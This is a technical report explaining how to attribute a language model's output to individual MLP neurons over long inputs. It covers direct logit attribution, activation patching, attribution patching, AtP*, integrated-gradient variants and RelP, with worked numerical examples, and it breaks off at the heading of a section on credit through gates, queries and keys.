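# Attributing a language model's output to its MLP neurons over long inputs

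## What does it mean for a neuron to contribute to an output?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a score for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Attribution means trying to work out which internal parts of the network produced a particular score. This report concerns the neurons in the model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. In a typical open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, these blocks hold about 5.6 billion of the 8 billion weights. When the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", we can ask how much of the score for "Rome" came from a given neuron.

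A neuron can contribute to an output in at least two ways. It can affect the score directly, or it can affect it through what the network computes afterwards. Both effects depend on the value the neuron is compared to. A neuron also takes a new value at every token, so each neuron at each token is a separate candidate for attribution. A long document has many more of these candidates, and most are far from the position where the model produces its answer.

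### The parts of the model

The model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the Llama 3 family, gives an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8B model, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through 32 layers. Every layer holds an attention block followed by an MLP block, and each block computes an output from the stream and adds it back in. In notation close to that of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream at position $t$ after layer $l$ is

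$$r_t^{(l)} = r_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)},$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP. Blocks only ever add. If a later block is to remove something, it has to add the negative of it.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP block works on each position separately.

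Most current open models use a gated MLP known as SwiGLU; *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among them. The block takes as input a normalised copy $x$ of the stream. To compute $x$, the model divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries and rescales each coordinate by a learned factor (RMSNorm, which *LLaMA* (2023) placed before every block). Two matrices, the gate projection and the up projection, each turn $x$ into a longer vector. The block applies a smooth nonlinearity, $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, to each coordinate of the gate vector. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. The block then multiplies the result by the up vector coordinate by coordinate, and a third matrix, the down projection, maps the product back to 4,096 numbers.

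One coordinate of that longer vector, after the multiplication and before the down projection, is what "neuron" means throughout. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes such a neuron by three weight vectors, which makes the whole thing easier to picture. Neuron $i$ has a gate vector $g_i$, an up vector $u_i$ and a down vector $d_i$, and its activation is

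$$h_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x).$$

Because the up half can have either sign, so can the activation. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, write the output of the block as a sum with one term per neuron:

$$m_t = \sum_i h_{t,i}\, d_i .$$

Training fixes the vector $d_i$, so it is the same for every token of every text, and only its coefficient varies. Neuron attribution relies on the fact that a neuron adds the same direction to the stream at each token, in varying amounts.

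Earlier work on tracing circuits instead treated the 4,096 coordinates of $m_t$ as the units. Arora and colleagues prefer the hidden coordinates, conjecturing that these make better units because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. They also count the same neuron at two positions as two distinct nodes, which matters a great deal for long texts.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and takes its dot product with an "unembedding" vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one logit per token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Attribution explains a single number, called the target. The target can be one logit or a difference of two, such as the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". A difference is often better because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and subtracting one logit from another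 cancels that constant.

A forward pass computes logits from tokens. A backward pass works backward from one target, using the chain rule to find how sensitive that target is to every earlier value in the computation.

### The direct contribution

Since every block only adds to the stream, the final stream is a sum, and so is each logit. Write $\sigma_t$ for the root mean square of the final stream at position $t$, and $w_v$ for the unembedding vector of token $v$ with the learned rescaling of the last normalisation multiplied in. Then

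$$\text{logit}_t(v) = \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\Big(r_t^{(0)} + \sum_l a_t^{(l)} + \sum_l m_t^{(l)}\Big)\cdot w_v .$$

Putting the neuron sum in place of $m_t^{(l)}$ gives each neuron its own term:

$$\text{direct contribution of neuron } i = \frac{h_{t,i}\,(d_i \cdot w_v)}{\sigma_t}.$$

The usual name for this is direct logit attribution. It costs one forward pass and some dot products.

For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates and the normalised input to the block is $x = (1, 1)$. A neuron with gate vector $(1.5, 0.5)$ and up vector $(0.8, -0.3)$ has a gate value of 2 and an up value of 0.5. SiLU(2) is 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 0.5 = 0.88. Suppose also that the down vector is $(0.4, -0.2)$, the unembedding vectors are $(3, 1)$ for "Rome" and $(1, 1)$ for "Paris", and $\sigma_t$ is 2. The down vector's dot product is 1.0 with the "Rome" vector and 0.2 with the "Paris" vector.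 The neuron therefore adds 0.88 × 1.0 / 2 = 0.44 to the "Rome" logit and 0.88 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.09 to the "Paris" logit, which raises "Rome" relative to "Paris" by 0.35.

The terms for all neurons, all attention outputs and the initial embedding add up exactly to the logit. But a neuron's term is already slightly off as a prediction of what would happen without the neuron, because removing it also changes $\sigma_t$. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that the logits are linear in the block outputs only while the normalisation factor stays fixed. This seems to be a minor problem in practice. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares the simple projection, which ignores the final normalisation, with an intervention on the direct path from neuron to logits. For the top three neurons of one MLP layer, the two methods gave essentially the same results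 and differed only in magnitude. Both methods measure direct effects, though, so their agreement is no evidence that direct effects are the ones that matter.

### What the direct view leaves out

Later layers take their input from a stream that already contains the neuron's output, so a neuron in layer 3 can affect the model's output even if its down vector is nearly orthogonal to every unembedding vector. It may activate a neuron in layer 20 whose down vector aligns with some of them, or change the attention weights in a later block. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes the result of projecting such components straight onto the vocabulary as a side effect of the direct path, and the interpretation it suggests as illusory.

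The formula also omits every position other than $t$, which is a more serious omission for long inputs. As McGrath and colleagues point out, a unit at any other position must act through at least one attention head to reach the logit, so its direct effect is zero by construction. Suppose a neuron fires on the token "Colosseum" and adds something about Rome to the stream there, and the model gives its answer at the token "in". Direct attribution assigns that neuron zero, however much it affected the answer. On a text of 1,000 tokens, direct attribution gives exactly zero to 99.9% of the nodes, and this share rises with the length of the text.

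A static method can recover part of what is missing without running the model again. It uses only the weights and the stored values from one forward pass, without gradients or interventions. It can start from the neurons with the largest direct contributions, then look for what activated them by finding earlier neurons whose down vectors have a large dot product with the later neurons' gate or up vectors. This recovers one step of the chain, but it is still an estimate from the weights and doesn't account for how the layers in between would respond if the earlier neuron were inactive.

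Later layers respond strongly when an earlier layer is removed. McGrath and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 short factual prompts, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers, this reduced the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though removing a layer also disrupts the later layers that depend on it. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution to make up the loss (the "Hydra effect" of the paper's title), and some late MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two reactions together restored roughly 70% of the lost logit. Removing early layers had a large effect, although their direct effect was almost zero.

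The toy neuron adds 0.44 to the logit of "Rome", and some later layer subtracts 0.30 when the neuron is present but only 0.10 when it is removed. Removing the neuron therefore lowers the logit by 0.44 − 0.20 = 0.24, a little over half of the 0.44 given by direct attribution.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which studies how DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, found something similar among the 45 components with the largest direct effects. The effect of intervening on them followed the direct effect "only somewhat", and for the top two it was much smaller. Neither study examined single MLP neurons, and McGrath and colleagues list the role of sequence length as an open question. So the direct view can be wrong in both directions, but these experiments don't measure how wrong it is for neurons in long documents.

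### Total effect, and the baseline it needs

Measuring a neuron's effect through every route at once requires changing the neuron and letting the rest of the network recompute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about indirect effects in general, which can only be measured by intervening. The standard intervention is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain with the Colosseum prompt in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one chosen value with the saved one. All later layers compute as usual, and the experimenter checks how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" have changed.

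For a node $n$, a target $T$, an input $x$ and a replacement value $b$, the total effect is

$$\text{TE}(n) = T(x) - T\big(x \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow b)\big),$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value by hand, whatever the earlier layers computed. With this sign, a positive number means that the node supported the target. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the contribution of a node in nearly the same way, averaging over pairs of prompts and keeping only the absolute size.

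A neuron's contribution can only be defined relative to a baseline activation $b$. Direct logit attribution implicitly sets $b$ to zero, because it counts the whole activation as the neuron's share. In the toy example, each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the difference between "Rome" and "Paris", so the neuron contributes 0.35 relative to zero. If its average activation over ordinary text is 0.80, the same activation contributes 0.03 relative to that average. If the neuron reaches 1.20 on the Louvre prompt, the contribution relative to that prompt is −0.13.

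The main advantage of zero as a baseline is its simplicity. Many neurons hardly ever take that value, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that setting components to an arbitrary zero can push the model well outside its normal range of operation. Using an average, or a value from another input, keeps the model closer to that range, but it removes only what varies across the chosen inputs and leaves what they share. Heimersheim and Nanda use this to isolate different parts of the model. Patching from the Louvre prompt finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt finds the parts that track the language.

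Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how much a neuron's measured contribution can depend on the baseline. The study tested 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin of the right option over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Replacing the original 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed the margin by about 1% at most, because these neurons hardly vary from question to question. Their typical size was 2.53, and their typical deviation from their own average was 0.12. The margin depends on their output, but that output carries no visible trace of which city the question is about. This is one preprint on a very small model, and the 12 neurons were found by searching for large zero-ablation effects, so the gap will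 usually be smaller. Both results are correct, so readers can't tell which kind of contribution a table of attribution scores reports unless it states its baseline.

The better baselines are harder to find for long inputs. A contrasting prompt has to line up with the original token by token, so that each node in one has a counterpart in the other. It's easy to swap a landmark in a five-word prompt, but a contract or a long conversation may have no natural contrasting prompt. Arora and colleagues use zero as the baseline when they compute scores for text without matched pairs.

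Patching nodes one at a time can also miss neurons that matter, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, knocking out each in turn changes nothing, and both score zero. (Starting from the contrasting prompt and restoring one neuron at a time would find both, but would miss pairs that only work together.) Unlike direct contributions, total effects therefore need not add up to the target. A document that states the same fact in five places seems likely to create such redundancy, but none of these experiments uses one.

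### How many nodes there are

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each for the 8B model, which makes 458,752 neurons in total. Each neuron is a separate node at every token, so the number of nodes is 458,752 times the number of tokens.

| Input length | Approximate amount of English | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 4 characters | 458,752 |
| 1,000 tokens | 3,900 characters | 459 million |
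| 131,072 tokens (the longest input Llama 3.1 accepts) | 516,000 characters | 60 billion |

Larger models have more neuron nodes for a prompt of the same length. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a prompt of only 1,024 tokens.

Activation patching needs a forward pass for each node. If a pass over 1,000 tokens took a tenth of a second, patching every node of the 8B model would take about a year and a half, for one target on one text. At full length, even at an optimistic one second per pass, it would take about 1,900 years. Running many patches in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Researchers therefore use total effect mainly as a standard for checking a few chosen nodes. To score all the nodes, they use gradients, which approximate the effect of every patch from a single backward pass.

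## How can one backward pass score every neuron?

Activation patching sets each node to its baseline value and reruns the model. Another method needs much less compute. It measures how fast the target changes as the node's activation moves slightly from its current value, and assumes that this rate holds all the way to the baseline.

### A straight-line estimate of every patch

Let $a$ be a node's activation on the input and $b$ its baseline value. Let $f(z)$ be the target when an experimenter sets the node to $z$ and the later layers recompute. The total effect is then $f(a) - f(b)$. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve $f$ with its tangent at $a$:

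$$f(b) \approx f(a) + (b-a)\,f'(a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{TE}(n) \approx (a-b)\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial n}.$$

A neuron's score is the difference in its activation multiplied by the gradient of the target with respect to that activation. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced this method, called attribution patching, as a fast approximation to activation patching. Other papers call the same product "input times gradient".

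Every node has its own function $f$, but all of these functions start from the same point, the unmodified run, so one backward pass serves them all. By the time the pass reaches the embeddings, it has computed the derivative of the target with respect to every activation on the way. Write $s_t$ for the gradient of the target with respect to the output of one MLP block at position $t$. Neuron $i$ adds $h_{t,i}\,d_i$ to that output, so its score is

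$$(h_{t,i} - b_{t,i})\,(d_i \cdot s_t).$$

The direct contribution has nearly the same form, with $w_v/\sigma_t$ in place of $s_t$. But $s_t$ covers every route from position $t$ to the target, including attention from later positions. A neuron at "Colosseum" can therefore get a score for an answer the model gives at "in".

One forward pass supplies the values of $a$, a second one on the contrasting input supplies the values of $b$, and the backward pass supplies the gradients. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total compute is about four forward passes. At a tenth of a second per forward pass, scoring every node of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 tokens takes less than half a second instead of a year and a half. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) uses the same three passes to score the connections between components.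 Each additional target needs another backward pass.

Because the estimate is linear, the estimated effect of patching 50 neurons in one layer is the sum of their 50 scores. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because the score of a neuron in layer 3 already includes its effect through a neuron in layer 20, and the sum would count that effect twice.

A tangent is most accurate for small changes. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, attribution patching agreed well with activation patching for single attention heads, but badly for the whole residual stream and the output of the first MLP layer. Normalisation explains part of this, because a change that makes up much of the stream also changes the factor that the model divides by. Nanda suggests that the first MLP layer works as an extension of the token embeddings, which are discrete, so a straight line between two of them may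 not mean much. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) also reports that attribution patching underestimates effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream of a 70-million-parameter model. A change to a single neuron is small, which favours the method, but scores for neurons in the first layer are probably less reliable than the rest.

### When the tangent misleads

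*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives a small example of saturation. A unit has activation $y = 2$, and the target is $\min(y, 1)$. (The paper prints max, but its numbers require min.) Setting $y$ to 0 lowers the target from 1 to 0, so the total effect is 1. But at $y = 2$ the target is flat, so the gradient and the score are both 0.

Attention has flat regions of this kind. The softmax turns raw matching scores between positions into attention weights, and Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key varies, its weight is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of its score. Suppose a neuron at "Colosseum" raises the matching score between "in" and "Colosseum" from −1 to 6. The attention weight rises from 0.27 to 0.998. If full attention to "Colosseum" adds 2 to the logit of "Rome", the neuron's effect through this attention weight is 0.73 × 2 = 1.46.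 But the slope of the sigmoid at 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 7 × 0.0025 × 2 = 0.035, about one fortieth of the true value.

Long inputs may make this worse. The attention weights at any position add up to 1, so when a position can attend to 10,000 tokens, nearly all of its weights are close to 0, where the sigmoid is flat as well. A neuron that keeps attention away from an irrelevant passage could get a score near 0, even if removing it would shift attention to that passage. How often this happens is unknown, and the individual prompt pairs that Kramár and colleagues tested have at most 16 tokens.

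The tangent can also overestimate an effect. If a later unit computes $\max(y-1, 0)$ and $y$ is 1.1, the target is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so the score relative to zero is 1.1, eleven times the total effect. Researchers worry less about overestimates because they can patch the top-scoring nodes one at a time and discard the false ones, but this check misses nodes whose scores are wrongly low.

Cancellation also produces scores that are too low. Suppose a neuron adds 2.0 to a logit directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

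### The repairs in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues addressed both problems in 2024 with a modified method, AtP\*. For each changed query or key, AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onward. In the "Colosseum" example, this would give the correct 0.73 × 2. Doing this naively for all keys requires computation that grows with the cube of the input length. The efficient version's computation grows with the square, as attention's does, and it takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

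This fix does little for MLP neurons, because it applies only to nodes that are themselves queries or keys. A neuron affects a key through the residual stream and a later attention block, and the neuron's score still depends on the gradient of the softmax.

The other repair, GradDrop, does apply to neurons. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then adds up the absolute values of the scores and divides by the number of layers minus one. In the cancellation example, suppose the model has 32 layers and one layer carries the whole indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and the other 30 passes give 0.02 each. The final score is 2.6 / 31 = 0.08, which is still too low but four times the original estimate of 0.02. GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per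 layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. For Llama 3.1 8B, this means 32 passes or about 17. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so the score no longer shows whether the neuron supported or opposed the target.

Kramár and colleagues tried GradDrop on Pythia-12B, using a prompt that gives Barcelona's country as Spain and a matching prompt for Beijing and China. It greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if their direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

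For neuron scores averaged over many prompt pairs, the AtP\* paper still recommends the plain method, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt and averaging reduces it. For a single pair, it recommends AtP\*. Someone explaining one long document has only a single pair, so they have to either run the extra passes or accept the risk of missing neurons. Patching random subsets of the low-scoring nodes can limit that risk by giving a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among them.

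### Averaging the gradient along a path

Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues deal with saturation differently. Instead of taking the slope at one end, integrated gradients (IG) averages it over the whole way from $b$ to $a$:

$$f(a) - f(b) = (a-b)\int_0^1 f'\big(b + \alpha(a-b)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

For a single node, this is exact by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the example with $\min(y,1)$, the slope is 1 as $y$ goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average slope, 0.5, times the distance, 2, gives the correct score of 1. In practice, a program averages the slope over a few points and loses some accuracy. With ten equal steps ending at $y = 2$, the slope is 1 at the end of four or five of them, depending on how the software treats the corner at $y = 1$, so the score is 0.8 or 1.0.

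IG was originally a way to attribute a network's output to its inputs, which in a language model are the token embeddings. It moves all the inputs together from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. In an appendix, Arora and colleagues compare three ways to extend this method to neurons inside the network.

**Conductance**, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, keeps the path from $x'$ to $x$ and uses the chain rule to pick out the share of each input's attribution that passes through neuron $y$:

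$$\text{Cond}(y) = \sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial T}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha .$$

The derivative $\partial y/\partial x_j$ is a problem because there is one for every pair of a neuron and an input coordinate. For one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 tokens, the full table of these derivatives, called a Jacobian, would have about 59 trillion entries. Roughly half of them are zero because no token affects earlier positions. Dhamdhere and colleagues worked with a much smaller image network, and still limited one experiment to 100 images because their computation scaled badly.

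Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that nobody needs this table. Along the path, each input coordinate changes at the constant rate $x_j - x'_j$. Multiplying that rate by $\partial y/\partial x_j$ and summing over all the inputs gives $dy/d\alpha$, the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes. The sum therefore disappears:

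$$\text{Cond}(y) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial T}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial T(x^{(k)})}{\partial y}\,\big(y^{(k)} - y^{(k-1)}\big).$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th of $n$ equally spaced points on the path, and $y^{(k)}$ is the neuron's activation there. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the program only needs to store the previous step's activations. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues got almost the same error with 10 steps as with 100.

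**IG-inputs**, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, follows the same path but averages the gradients first and multiplies by the neuron's total change afterwards:

$$\text{IG-inputs}(y) = \big(y(x) - y(x')\big)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial T(x^{(k)})}{\partial y}.$$

IG-inputs equals conductance only if the neuron changes at a steady rate along the path, which gated neurons often don't. When the gate value is large and positive, SiLU hardly changes it, so the activation is roughly the product of two numbers that both grow with the block's input, and so rises roughly with its square. Suppose the activation is $y = 2\alpha^2$ and the target is again $\min(y,1)$. The neuron reaches 1 when $\alpha$ is about 0.71, so the slope is 1 for the first 71% of the path and 0 after that. IG-inputs gives 2 × 0.71 ≈ 1.41, while conductance gives the correct 1.

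**IG-activations**, from Marks and colleagues, leaves the text alone and moves the neuron itself from its baseline to its actual value:

$$\text{IG-activations}(y) = (a-b)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial T\big(x \mid \text{do}(y \leftarrow b + \tfrac{k}{n}(a-b))\big)}{\partial y}.$$

Moving one neuron at a time would reproduce its total effect but would take more computation than patching it. Marks and colleagues therefore process many nodes in parallel, which works as long as none of them lies downstream of another. This condition holds for all the neurons in one MLP layer, at every position, but not for neurons in different layers, so the number of backward passes grows with the model's depth as well as with the number of steps. Arora and colleagues report that IG took 10 backward passes in their own tests. If each MLP layer needs its own 10, as Marks and colleagues' description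 implies, the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B need 320.

| Method | What moves along the path | What multiplies the gradient | Backward passes with 10 steps, 32 layers | Score in the example with $y = 2\alpha^2$ (total effect 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | nothing | the neuron's total change | 1 | 0 |
| Conductance | the token embeddings | the neuron's change at each step | 10 | 1 |
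| IG-inputs | the token embeddings | the neuron's total change | 10 | 1.41 |
| IG-activations | the neurons of one layer | the neuron's total change | 10 per layer, up to 320 | 1 |

The three methods also differ in what they attribute. Conductance and IG-inputs attribute the difference between two inputs. To do this, they run the model on blends of embeddings that correspond to no real text, such as a point halfway between "Colosseum" and "Louvre". IG-activations keeps the text the same and attributes the effect of resetting one layer. Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled of the three, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it. For example, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) defines its IG comparison method with the IG-inputs formula.

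Moving many neurons together helps when they are redundant. Suppose five neurons in one layer each respond to a different mention of the same fact, each has activation 1, and the target is the smaller of their sum and 1. Patching any one neuron to zero leaves the target unchanged, and attribution patching also gives all five a score of zero. If all five rise from 0 to 1 together, the target stops rising a fifth of the way along, when their sum reaches 1. IG therefore gives each neuron 0.2, and the scores add up to the full target.

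Conductance scores across a hidden layer add up to the difference in output between the two inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this property completeness (conservation in this report). Their proof assumes that all information passes through that layer, but in a transformer the residual stream carries information around every MLP block, so the neurons of one MLP layer account for only part of the difference. RelP, which freezes the model's nonlinear steps as constants, is designed to achieve conservation with a single backward pass.

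### Another text or zero as the baseline

With a matched pair of inputs, neurons that respond equally to both score zero, so the scores exclude general processing such as recognising English. Nanda considers this the main point of patching. Many nodes can also be ruled out in advance, because attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so all activations before the first changed token are identical in the two runs. If two texts of 1,000 tokens first differ at token 901, 90% of the nodes score exactly zero.

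The alternative, which Arora and colleagues call unpaired, sets $b$ to zero, so the attribution-patching score becomes $a\,\partial T/\partial n$ and needs only one forward pass. Neurons that do general work now keep their scores, although choosing a difference of two logits as the target removes those that raise both logits equally. The step from $a$ to $b$ can also be much longer, which tends to make the tangent less reliable. For the 12 neurons in Yavuz's study, zero was about 20 times as far from $a$ as their own average was.

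Matched pairs mostly come from templates. Arora and colleagues use sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", which differ only in the number of the noun. They point out that real text follows no template, and that for many interesting behaviours researchers have no hypothesis to build a pair from. Even for prompts of eight tokens, Kramár and colleagues had to pick cities and countries whose names were single tokens. In a 20-page guide to the Colosseum, replacing the name with "the Louvre" would leave in the gladiators and emperors, which also suggest Rome. Rewriting those passages too would change their length, so later tokens would no longer line up between the two versions.

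An unrelated text of the same length is always available. Kramár and colleagues also tested attribution patching with two short, unrelated passages, and it was only somewhat less effective at finding the most important nodes than with carefully matched prompts. But an unrelated text differs from the original in nearly every respect, so the comparison no longer isolates the landmark's effect. Without a matched text, a researcher can estimate which neurons the logit of "Rome" depends on, but can't tell from the scores which of them are responding to the Colosseum.

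## How do attribution methods handle the model's nonlinear steps?

Integrated gradients accounts for the model's nonlinearity by running the model many times. Another approach is to linearize the model itself. Between the tokens and the logits, a model like Llama has only four kinds of nonlinear step: the division in RMSNorm, the SiLU function, the product of gate and up values, and the attention softmax. Treating parts of these steps as constants for a given input leaves the outputs unchanged but makes the gradients much simpler, so one backward pass is enough.

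The idea comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, 2015). LRP divides the target among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among that unit's own inputs, and so on down to the tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the guiding principle as conservation, which means that the shares in every layer add up to the logit. Early versions for transformers applied these rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the MLP's activation function, so they were of little use for MLP neurons.

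Later backward methods score a neuron with the same formula as attribution patching with a zero baseline, $h_{t,i}\,(d_i \cdot s_t)$, and change only how the backward pass computes $s_t$.

### The rules of RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with one that follows LRP rules. Arora and colleagues developed the same method in parallel and applied it to single MLP neurons. The table gives the rules for a Llama-style model.

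| Step | What RelP does in the backward pass | Input times gradient, as a multiple of the step's output: plain | With RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | treats the denominator as a constant | 0 | 1 |
| SiLU | treats the sigmoid factor as a constant | varies | 1 |
| Attention | treats the attention weights as constants | varies | 1 |
| Gate times up | halves the gradient | 2 | 1 |

The plain gradient does worst on **RMSNorm**. Doubling the whole stream also doubles the denominator, so the output stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The plain scores of everything in the final stream therefore add up to zero, however large the logit is. If the final stream is $(2, 2)$, with a root mean square of 2, and the unembedding vector for "Rome" is $(3, 1)$ as before, the logit is (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. Plain input times gradient gives the two coordinates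 scores of 1 and −1. With the denominator frozen at 2, the scores are 3 and 1, which add up to the logit.

**SiLU** multiplies a number $z$ by its sigmoid. RelP freezes the sigmoid at its current value. Since SiLU(0) is 0, this frozen factor is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point, whereas the ordinary gradient is the slope of the tangent. The two slopes can differ in sign. At $z = -2$, SiLU is −0.24 and the tangent slopes downward, so input times the ordinary gradient gives +0.18. Input times the frozen factor gives −0.24, which is exactly how much SiLU changes when $z$ goes from 0 to −2.

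**Attention** becomes a weighted sum of value vectors with fixed weights. This makes the step linear, but it leaves out every effect that works by changing the weights. The neuron in the earlier example raised the logit of "Rome" by 1.46 by drawing attention to "Colosseum", but attribution patching gives this effect a score of 0.035 and RelP gives it exactly 0.

These rules don't change the forward pass, but the software treats some values as constants in the backward pass. For the product of gate and up values, it adds half the product as usual and half as a constant, which leaves the value unchanged and halves the gradient. For the linear layers, RelP can use the ordinary gradient, though Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also list variants that reduce noise or give more weight to positive contributions.

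The rules must be adapted to each architecture. GPT-2's MLP, for example, has no gate, so it needs no halving. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues consider the need to adapt the rules a disadvantage compared with attribution patching, which works on any model unchanged. They also found that correlations with activation patching rose sharply for the residual stream and MLP outputs, but less for attention outputs.

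### Why the gradient has to be halved

If a neuron has an input of 2, a gate weight of 1 and an up weight of 3, its gate value is 2 and its up value is 6. Its activation is then SiLU(2) × 6 = 1.762 × 6 = 10.57. A conserving method should give the input a score of 10.57, because nothing else contributes to the activation.

Plain input-times-gradient gives 23.66. Freezing the sigmoid factor at 0.881 removes the part that comes from the curve of SiLU and leaves 21.14. This is still exactly twice the activation, so halving it gives the activation itself, 10.57.

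The factor of 2 holds for any neuron and any input. Write $c$ for the frozen sigmoid factor, so that the frozen neuron computes

$$h(x) = c\,(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x).$$

If $x$ grows by a factor $\alpha$, both brackets grow by $\alpha$, so $h(\alpha x) = \alpha^2 h(x)$. Functions with this property are called homogeneous of degree 2. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ gives

$$x \cdot \nabla h(\alpha x) = 2\alpha\, h(x),$$

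and at $\alpha = 1$ this becomes $x \cdot \nabla h(x) = 2h(x)$. This is Euler's theorem for degree 2. Arora and colleagues also show it directly. The gradient has one term for the gate and one for the up projection:

$$x \cdot \nabla h = \underbrace{c\,(u \cdot x)(g \cdot x)}_{\text{through the gate}} + \underbrace{c\,(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)}_{\text{through the up projection}} = 2h(x).$$

Each route alone accounts for the whole activation, so adding the two together counts it twice. The same theorem explains the other rows of the table. A normalisation step has degree 0, so its scores sum to zero, and a linear step has degree 1, so it needs no correction.

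The whole model conserves the total score because each block does. Let $s$ be the modified gradient at the residual stream just after an MLP block. The stream there is $r + m$, where $r$ is the stream before the block and $m$ is the MLP's output, so the total score is $(r + m) \cdot s$. Before the block, $r$ gets $r \cdot s$ through the residual connection and, under the half rule, exactly $m \cdot s$ through the MLP, which gives the same total. Attention moves credit between positions without changing the total. At every layer, the scores of the full residual stream over all positions therefore add up to the target.

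The neurons of one MLP block account for only the $m \cdot s$ part. The proof requires layers without bias terms, since a bias contributes to the output without belonging to any input. It also assumes a baseline of zero. With a matched text as the baseline, RelP multiplies the same gradient by the difference in activation, and the scores need not add up to the difference in the target.

Without the half rule, credit would double each time it passed through a gated MLP. A route through ten of them would be overweighted by a factor of 1,024 relative to a direct route to the logit.

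### Sending credit through the gate, queries and keys

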